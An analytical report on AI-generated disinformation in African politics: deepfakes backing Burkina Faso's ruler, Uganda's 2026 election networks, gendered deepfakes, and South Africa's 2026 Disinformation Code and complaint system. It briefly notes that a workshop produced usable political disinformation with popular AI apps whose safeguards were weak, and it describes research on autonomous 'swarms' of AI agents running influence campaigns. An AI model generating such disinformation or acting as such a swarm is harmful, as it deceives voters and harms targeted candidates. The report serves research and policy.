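All six forms of AI disinformation appear in both Africa and Europe, and people mostly use the same commercial tools. Fraud and sexual deepfakes are more common than political ones on both continents. The differences are mainly in the conditions surrounding the technology. Mobile data is expensive in much of Africa, AI tools handle many African languages and settings badly, and places of worship or personal contacts may spread a message just as effectively for less money. Attribution is also harder in Africa. Allen and Nehring found that Russia had used every form in Europe. They knew of no case where investigators had caught it using AI in its African campaigns, but they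 rightly add that few people were looking.

Participants in a small workshop the researchers ran in November 2024 found that popular AI applications could produce usable disinformation about African politics, and that safeguards were generally weaker on that topic than for prominent Western subjects.

The study's recommendations follow from these differences. AI companies should work with local researchers and journalists on better safeguards. Media organisations should cover AI in digital literacy training and take their examples from the platforms people use most, such as WhatsApp, and schools should teach good and bad uses of AI. Governments should write only laws their officials can enforce, and should negotiate jointly with technology companies. Researchers should learn enough African history to understand why anti-colonial messages appeal to people, so that they don't attribute all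 of them to foreign influence. The public should have reliable places to check claims. According to the study, citizens expect the state to lead the fight against disinformation, even though the state is itself a major spreader of it.

Allen and Nehring go further than ISS had on platform data. They write that researchers' access must be "established by law", which removes the tension between ISS's request for data and Allen's advice against legislation.

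### Counterfeit journalists

Allen took up one part of the study, the invention of reporters, in her April 2025 article for the Institute for Security Studies. Percepto International, an Israeli firm, had created a French-Ghanaian "investigative journalist" with her own website and social media profile, and used her to place material in African media and to smear local politicians and international organisations. Allen also cited an Al Jazeera investigation into "ghost reporters", bylines that used the identities of dead people. Pro-Russian articles under these bylines had appeared in at least 12 African countries.

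The ghost reporters are another case where it is unclear how much AI matters, because putting a dead person's name on an article doesn't require it. AI supplies a steady flow of copy and a face that no reverse image search will find. Either way, the deception relies on an editor publishing a contributor without checking that the person exists.

Allen thought rules for social media would probably miss this, since the material reaches readers through news outlets. She proposed making AI awareness part of newsroom training and running public campaigns that treat professional journalism like a brand that needs protection from counterfeits. The training is cheap and aimed at the right people, but the campaigns depend on readers valuing professional journalism, and Allen and Nehring report low trust in traditional media in many parts of the continent.

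### Burkina Faso's ruler

Burkina Faso had one of the continent's first political video deepfakes. After Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in a coup in September 2022, videos circulated in which supposed pan-Africanists urged citizens to support the junta. The speakers were stock avatars from Synthesia, a commercial program for making training and marketing videos.

By 2026 there was far more of this material. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power*, an article on its African Futures blog, describes hundreds of fake clips that show pop stars and Donald Trump endorsing Traoré, or show him drawing much larger crowds than the Pope. Meanwhile, the jihadist insurgency he promised to end has intensified. ISS argues that AI now helps rulers like him inflate their popularity and drown out scrutiny faster and more cheaply than a human troll farm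 could.

The clips may make Traoré's rule more popular, but there is no election for them to influence. His government has banned political parties and abolished the independent electoral commission, and he has told a state broadcaster that democracy "isn't for us".

It is also unclear how much of the material comes from the regime. ISS notes that the largest share of posts promoting the Traoré myth often comes from outside Burkina Faso. Some of the people posting them may be sincere admirers or may just want views. The other early adopters ISS names are Kagame's government in Rwanda and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. Rwanda fits the argument that AI favours incumbents, but the Rapid Support Forces fit it less well because they are fighting the army for power. AI probably does favour incumbents who already control the press and can punish critics, but most of that advantage comes from those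 existing powers.

ISS argues more convincingly that governments present foreign-agent laws as protection against outside interference, but often word them loosely enough to treat criticism of domestic policy as a foreign plot. This is a good reason to be careful with laws against "foreign disinformation". It also complicates ISS's own proposal that Western donors pay to train African journalists and researchers, because a journalist with Western funding is an obvious target for such laws.

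ISS puts some hope in a March 2025 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. The commission asked the Union's special rapporteur on freedom of expression to develop guidelines on information integrity online, and invited civil society groups, regulators and African technology companies to monitor how the platforms perform. Guidelines will not restrain Traoré, though they could help a regulator that wants to act well.

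### Uganda's January 2026 election

Uganda voted on 15 January 2026. Yoweri Museveni, whose National Resistance Movement (NRM) has governed since 1986, won 71.65 per cent in the official count, against 24.72 per cent for Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer known as Bobi Wine, according to allAfrica's *Uganda*. Allen described the online campaign in the Institute for Security Studies' *Uganda's Digital Duel Reveals the Latest Election Manipulation Tactics* (2026), published on 4 November. Her article summarises another study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, based on online data, open-source investigation and fieldwork in Uganda. She called the full report "upcoming", and it does not appear to have been published by early December. Until it is, readers cannot check the sample size or how the researchers identified AI content.

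They found two rival networks. One supported the NRM and used both paid and ideological influencers to bring the party's factions together. The other supported Bobi Wine's National Unity Platform (NUP), which relied on coordinated reposting and on Ugandans abroad. Both sides used "buzzers", which are sock puppets whose operators are often paid. The rivalry dates back to at least the 2021 election, which an earlier report for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung examined mainly through two opposing hashtags, #WeAreRemovingADictator and #SecureYourFuture. During that election the government paid staff at a citizens' liaison centre to create fake accounts, and one employee said he had made more than 40.

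The NRM's operation in 2026 was more elaborate. State-aligned influencers took over a popular YouTube entertainment channel to present a party that has ruled for 40 years as one for the young. The channel streamed rallies, and the operators recut the footage as election explainers, then passed these to influencers on the party's payroll, who spread them across other platforms as supposedly neutral reporting. A network with at least nine nodes repackaged the material as "The Longest Online Rally". In a separate campaign, Jazz with Jajja, ordinary Ugandans could supposedly ask Museveni questions, but paid influencers filled much of the audience.

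AI played a supporting role in this. The network's material included some deepfakes alongside real videos taken out of context, but Allen gives no figure for either. Other sources also found AI content but did not show that it dominated. Gore (2026), in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda’s 2026 Elections*, reported altered images and manipulated videos early in the campaign. The Independent (2026), a Ugandan news magazine, describes *Democracy in the Feeds*, a separate study of about a million posts on TikTok, X and Facebook. The study lists AI content among the influences on the campaign, along with influencers, recommendation algorithms and state control.

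The people running foreign accounts were more visibly interested in AI images. Accounts aligned with Russia or with Donald Trump's MAGA movement used Ugandan election hashtags to spread messages about the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. After the vote, false stories circulated that African soldiers were being drafted for the American war with Iran. The Institute for Security Studies judged the foreign role marginal and saw no concerted attempt to swing the result. The people behind these accounts seem to have been trying more to reach Ugandans than to influence their votes.

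Allen offers all this as a warning to election monitors elsewhere. Monitors who watched only party accounts and official advertising would have missed the entertainment channel and the planted audience, and covert promotion leaves no record of who paid. Monitors should also watch for attacks on the press. The government had barred the Nation Media Group's main outlets from election rallies, and days before the vote someone still unidentified hacked a national media platform.

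The internet shutdown probably mattered more than any of the fakes. The communications regulator cut off the whole country on 13 January, and CIVICUS's *Uganda* reports that the regulator's stated aim was to prevent disinformation and electoral fraud. Allen writes of a week-long shutdown, while TND News Uganda (2026) reports a full blackout of about four days and a block on the main social media platforms until 26 January. Nobody could document irregularities online in real time, and fact-checkers could not easily reach voters. As in Mauritius, the authorities cited the danger of false content to justify a measure that also blocked accurate information.

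### Women candidates

A deepfake can affect an election by persuading voters or by driving a candidate out. *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026), a report for the African civic technology group Pollicy, draws on monitoring by local organisations in Uganda, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Tanzania.

They describe three Ugandan cases. In the first, somebody put the face of a young parliamentary candidate onto another person's body in a compromising video. Her supporters called it a deepfake, and critics replied that she might have leaked it herself for attention. The liar's dividend also harms real victims like her, who find it harder to clear their names when the public is used to politicians falsely claiming that footage is fake. In the second, manipulated images showed a senior woman politician as gravely ill, with comments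 wishing her dead. In the third, a student cloned the voice of the Speaker of Parliament to make her appear to attack Museveni, days before she sought a senior party post. The third case is the best documented because the student pleaded guilty.

Outside Uganda, the evidence for deepfakes is thinner. One Tanzanian video combined AI audio with a real speech by President Samia Suluhu Hassan, but two others were old footage from Kenya and Nepal. The attacks in Cameroon were mostly unsupported rumours about money and sex, or insults about women's marital status. One woman left the race to escape the abuse. The report contains no counts and says it lacks the data for a proper comparison with men.

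Even so, Nyamwire and Iyer identify a kind of damage that studies of networks and hashtags easily miss. Allen and Nehring's European cases lend this finding some support. Turkey's election was one of the few in which they thought a deepfake had any effect, and there a male presidential candidate withdrew after a pornographic attack. Pollicy's partners want electoral commissions to provide fast channels for reporting online harassment, and parties to defend their women candidates publicly. Neither measure requires a new law on AI or proof of how a video was made.

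### Swarms

People ran the buzzer accounts in Uganda. A program that could run thousands of such accounts, remember what each had said and adjust to the replies would be a much bigger change than a better deepfake. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities that coordinate, divide up the work and adapt as they run an influence campaign. Using a chatbot to write posts is not enough to make the Rwandan network a swarm under this definition.

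Their paper, from October 2026, reports no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The components exist and are becoming cheaper, and small models on ordinary computers can already write political posts in the voices of different invented people. According to the paper, mixed operations are likely to come first, with people supplying the strategy, local knowledge and languages while AI supplies the volume. Uganda's paid networks already have the people for this. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a competent swarm would look like many unconnected users.

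Schroeder and colleagues, whose case studies are Mali and Ethiopia, also point out that any such campaign would have limited direct reach. About 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But a manufactured trend can still reach people offline through a radio presenter who mistakes it for public opinion.

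## South Africa's 2026 local elections and the code on AI content

South Africans elected their municipal councils on 4 November 2026. On 18 February that year, ISS hosted the Disinformation Dialogue in Cape Town with the European Union's delegation, four European embassies and the government of Flanders. Mosotho Moepya, the IEC's chair, told the meeting that the main challenge of 2026 would be generative AI in local settings. He expected national falsehoods to give way to "ward-specific deceptions" (a ward elects a single councillor), and repeated a forecast by the South African National Editors' Forum of a "flurry of deepfakes". SAnews, the government's news agency, reported his remarks in *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk* (2026).

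Moepya also named the procedures he thought most vulnerable: the voters' roll, the transport of ballot boxes and the hand count at voting stations. People do this work, and anyone with a phone can film them and misdescribe what they are doing. He turned out to be right about the ballot boxes. The IEC's plans included web portals, free of data charges, where voters could check their registration and ward boundaries, and direct links between fact-checkers and both community radio stations and youth networks.

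### Why local contests are harder to watch

Maropene Ramokgopa, the minister for planning, opened the meeting. In her address (Ramokgopa, 2026, in *Disinformation Dialogue 2026*), she described how community WhatsApp groups and voice notes fill gaps in information long before officials respond. She said that AI could produce voice notes in indigenous languages for a single ward, invent a councillor's statement or send out a false registration alert, but she cited no South African case.

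The worry is still reasonable, because AI makes fakes much cheaper to produce. A fake once had to reach a large audience to be worth making, but now it can be worth targeting a few thousand people. A local fake is also easier to believe than the fake Trump endorsement of MK was. For example, a candidate might plausibly promise houses to his relatives in a voice note. Few people outside the ward would recognise his voice, and national newsrooms would have little reason to investigate.

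On WhatsApp, a correction has to travel through the same closed groups as the rumour, and depends on members being willing to contradict their neighbours. Setona reports in *IEC rallies media against election misinformation* that a government communicator warned about how fast false content spreads on WhatsApp and Telegram. However, people in a ward can often check a local claim more easily than a national audience could, for example by walking to a voting station that is said to have closed.

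### What voters told the IEC

In September Adivhaho Ramaite took up Moepya's warning for ISS Today, in an article republished as allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). The article relies on the IEC's Voter Participation Survey, in which the share of respondents who felt confident recognising fake news fell from 62 per cent in 2023 to 52 per cent in 2025/26. Only 18 per cent said they regularly verified election information before liking or sharing it. Social media was a source of election information for 23 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2021, but television (71 per cent) and radio (38 per cent) were still more common.

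Ramaite treats the fall in confidence as a reason for new rules. It could equally be good news, because fakes have improved and people who know this should be less confident. The 18 per cent is more worrying, particularly as people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. The social media figure probably understates how much election content people see there. According to figures Ramaite cites, South Africans spend roughly three and a half hours a day on these platforms, and someone who scrolls past a false claim may not think of the app as a source.

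Ramaite wrote that South Africa had not yet had a major election crisis linked to deepfakes, which agrees with what DFRLab and others found in 2024. Ramaite still argued for acting because AI content was becoming cheaper and harder to detect.

### The Disinformation Code

The IEC published a draft code for comment on 30 June and gazetted the final version on 4 September, two months before the vote. The code binds parties, candidates and anyone who acts on their instructions, on their authority or for reward, according to the Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026). Because it covers people who act for reward, it applies to influencers paid by parties, a trade ISS has studied, even if those influencers belong to no party. It forbids fake accounts, bot networks and coordinated inauthentic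 behaviour. Parties must check facts before sharing them and label political advertising so that the public can see who is behind it.

They must also label AI-generated content before they distribute it. The June draft, the Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation in the Local Government Elections* (2026), says that in doing this a party should consider the purpose and likely consequence of the content, how much of it is synthetic, and the public importance of avoiding confusion about what is authentic. This is sensible, since a poster with an AI-generated sky needs no warning, but it leaves each party to judge its own case. Labels are also easy to lose, as happened with the AI picture of Cape Town potholes in 2024.

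Another clause in the draft addressed the liar's dividend without using the term. Parties undertook not to share content intended to discredit legitimate criticism or reporting "by improperly labelling it as false". That would cover a candidate who dismissed a genuine recording as a deepfake. The clause is unusual because most rules in this area deal only with fake content.

The draft gave parties 24 hours to correct false information and 72 hours to report online disinformation to Real411. The final Code allows 36 hours for each, starting when the party becomes aware of the problem. The limit is least useful just before an election, because a party that learned of a false post at 8 p.m. on 3 November could comply by correcting it at 8 a.m. on 5 November, after voting had ended.

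Because the Code is part of the wider Electoral Code of Conduct, a breach carries the sanctions in the Municipal Electoral Act of 2000. The Electoral Court can issue a warning, impose a fine of up to R200,000 (about US$12,000), ban a party from advertising, reduce its votes, disqualify its candidates or cancel its registration. A breach is also an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison. Even the maximum fine is small for a large party, at about 4 per cent of what parties spent on Google ads in the first five months of 2024. Losing votes or candidates would harm a party far more, but the court will probably keep those penalties for serious cases.

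The Code adds safeguards against manipulation by parties, but it places no duties on ordinary users or the platforms. A supporter who makes a deepfake without being paid or asked to does not have to label it, and X does not have to remove it. Before the Code appeared, the Campaign on Ethics, a Johannesburg non-profit, had argued that South African voters had fewer safeguards against online manipulation than voters in many other democracies, the technology news site ITWeb reported.

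Ordinary users are still subject to an older and harsher rule. Section 69(2) of the Act forbids anyone to publish false information with the intention of influencing an election, and the maximum sentence is again ten years. Read literally, the section applies even to people who did not know the information was false. The draft Code interprets it as applying only to those who knew the information was false or had no reasonable grounds to believe it. An influencer who took money from a foreign government, with no party involved, would probably be covered by this section but not by the Code.

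A breach will often be hard to prove. If a party paid influencers through a middleman, as Russia may have done in 2024, the IEC would have to trace the payment before it could show that the party was responsible for the posts.

### From a complaint to a decision

A voter who receives a voice note claiming that her voting station has moved can submit it to Real411 through the website or the app, with supporting evidence. The Digital Complaints Committee checks whether the complaint falls within its scope, and a sub-committee decides what to do. It may refer the matter to the IEC, the police, the Human Rights Commission, the Press Ombud or the Electoral Court. Real411 then tells her the outcome. If she disagrees, she can write to its secretariat with the complaint number and her reasons, and an Appeals Committee considers the case. SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026) describes these steps but gives no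 deadline for any of them.

Real411 assesses complaints independently but can only recommend action. The IEC reviews the recommendation and can then go to the Electoral Court, refer the content to the platform or issue a public correction. For the voice note, a correction is likely to be the most useful option, because a court is unlikely to rule before the polls close and a platform that cannot read private messages cannot search them for other copies.

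On 20 October, fifteen days before the vote, the IEC announced an agreement with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Moxii Africa, the new name of Media Monitoring Africa. According to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026), the companies agreed to cooperate in good faith, join a working group and support training for parties. The IEC expects them to prioritise the content it refers, but they apply their own policies and do not have to share confidential user data. Sy Mamabolo, the chief electoral officer, said the agreement allowed "instantaneous remedial action", which is much stronger than anything in these terms. The terms closely resemble those of 2024, listed in the Press Council's *Electoral Commission partners with social media giants to combat disinformation*. They also do not address researchers' access to data, which ISS had asked for.

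X is not among the partners. The Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Commission on multi-stakeholder partnership to combat disinformation in 2021 municipal elections* (2021) records that the platform, then called Twitter, joined for the 2021 local elections. Under Elon Musk, it stayed out of the 2024 agreement. TechCentral (2026) argued before the vote that the IEC needed enforceable disclosure rules for synthetic political content and a working agreement with X to keep up with new fakes. The Code introduced such rules, at least for parties, but the IEC never reached a working agreement with X.

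The day after the vote, ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reported that of 34 Real411 complaints, 58.8 per cent (20) concerned X, 23.5 per cent (eight) TikTok, and 8.8 per cent (three) each Facebook and WhatsApp. These counts are small, and they measure where people notice and report content. Anyone can report a public post on X, but a WhatsApp message reaches Real411 only if a recipient passes it on, so the low WhatsApp count is not evidence that the platform was free of misinformation.

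### What circulated around the vote

The best-documented use of AI by a party came before the Code existed. Kaiser (2026), in *DA slams ANC over parody of Tania Campbell and Ekurhuleni mayoral candidate*, reported on 20 August that the DA had objected to an ANC parody made with AI. The clip of about a minute purported to show Campbell and the candidate, Khathu Rasilingwane, in what looked like a mayoral office. If the clip had appeared two weeks later, the Code would probably have required the ANC to label it. It would not necessarily have banned the clip, because the final version permits satire and parody, which the June draft had not mentioned.

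The second case involved an image of President Cyril Ramaphosa leaning out of a car and throwing cash to people by the road. Renaldo Gouws, a former DA member of parliament who had since joined the Freedom Front Plus, posted it on 26 October. It was the thumbnail for a YouTube video but did not appear in the footage. The video did include a genuine news clip of Ramaphosa on the campaign trail, handing an elderly woman R2,000 (about US$120) for knitted jerseys. Some users had already called that payment vote-buying. Africa Check, in an article republished by allAfrica as *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026), pointed to misshapen banknotes and hands, and the detection tool SynthID found a high chance that AI had made or edited the image.

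This fake exaggerated something that had really happened, so it was easier to believe than most of the 2024 ones. By the time Africa Check published on 5 November, the day after the vote, other people had shared the image in Facebook groups without a disclaimer. The Code required Gouws to label the image only if he was a candidate or was acting for a party, and it probably didn't require the people who copied it into those groups to do so.

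The third case involved a genuine video and no AI. Late on 2 November, a TikTok user posted footage from Ward 19 of Rustenburg of people in IEC clothing in a car with a ballot box and what looked like ballot papers. Popular accounts on X shared it as evidence of rigging, and a Facebook post claimed that ANC officials had stolen ballots. The officials were returning with the sealed box from home visits, which South Africans who cannot get to a voting station may apply for in order to vote during the two days before election day. Africa Check explained this on 3 November in an article that appears on allAfrica as *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence* (2026). It added that similar videos had circulated in 2024 and that some of the old footage was circulating again.

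Moepya had therefore correctly predicted the target, down to the ballot box, and the scale, down to a single ward, but not the tool. Other reports from the last days of the campaign are similar. Mamabolo spoke of videos of IEC staff posted without context. allAfrica's *Rigging Claims, Xenophobia Raise Fears of Polling Station Tensions* (2026) described unverified rigging claims alongside posts that blamed foreigners. Tshikota's *Misinformation, disinformation and the threat to electoral integrity* (Daily Maverick, 2026) described the IEC as becoming a target, though ISS had found that it already was one in 2024.

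### How many complaints were there?

Published counts of election misinformation complaints differ widely. Patel (2026), in *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*, gave a figure of more than 700 by 20 October, while ITWeb reported 34 on 5 November. ITWeb's figure cannot be a total for the campaign, because Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections* reports 184 complaints between 31 July and 31 August alone. At that rate, 34 complaints would take less than a week. ITWeb does not state the period, but its figure most likely covers only the days around the vote.

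Even the figure of 700 complaints is hard to interpret. According to Ramokgopa, Real411 received 99 complaints around the 2019 election and 289 around the 2024 one, so the number seems to have more than doubled since 2024. But only 60 per cent of the August complaints concerned the election, and the 700 may also include unrelated complaints. The Code must have added some too, since from September it required parties to report any online disinformation they came across. Complaints would rise if disinformation grew, but also if the new system worked.

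The totals are even less useful for measuring AI's role. Patel reported that many complaints involved misused photographs and AI-generated content but did not separate the two, so no figure can be compared with the roughly 3 per cent of complaints that involved AI in 2024. The recurring themes in August were claims of political collusion, fake IEC job adverts, unverified accusations of corruption, and legitimate scrutiny mixed with speculation, none of which requires AI. Some people who complained would also not have known whether AI was involved. Avi Moodley of the state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research said before the vote that even researchers grew tired of trying to tell what was real.

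As of early December, nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the campaign, which is unsurprising because ISS took about nine months to publish its paper on 2024. For now, the evidence that AI played a modest part consists of a handful of fact-checks and officials' statements.

### ISS and binding rules

Ramaite called the Code "a vital step" and its provisions badly needed, whereas Allen, writing in the same series in March 2024, had advised against legislation. The two writers were discussing different instruments, so their disagreement need not mean that ISS changed its position. Allen was discussing broad legislation of the European kind. The Code comes from an independent electoral commission and applies only to people who choose to stand for office and those who work for them. Penalties are decided by a court rather than a minister. The Code would therefore be hard to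 use against a protest movement like #EndSARS.

The draft code had one worrying provision, which forbade parties to spread views that "improperly undermine" trust in the IEC. A separate clause protected lawful criticism, but a small party with a sound complaint about the count might still hesitate to make it publicly.

Allen's fear that governments would misuse such laws applies better to section 69(2), which has been law for 25 years and covers everyone. On 6 November the government's deputy spokesperson, William Baloyi, called misinformation and disinformation "criminal acts" and said the police had already made arrests, according to SAnews' *Government reiterates warning against election misinformation* (2026). His description is too broad, because under the draft Code's interpretation of the section, someone who shares a false story in good faith and on reasonable grounds commits no offence.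 One of his examples was people who photograph themselves with a marked ballot paper, which may well be illegal but doesn't involve false information.

The Disinformation Code was temporary and lapsed when the IEC declared the results. The commission issued it under the Act that governs municipal elections, so the next national election will need a separate code.
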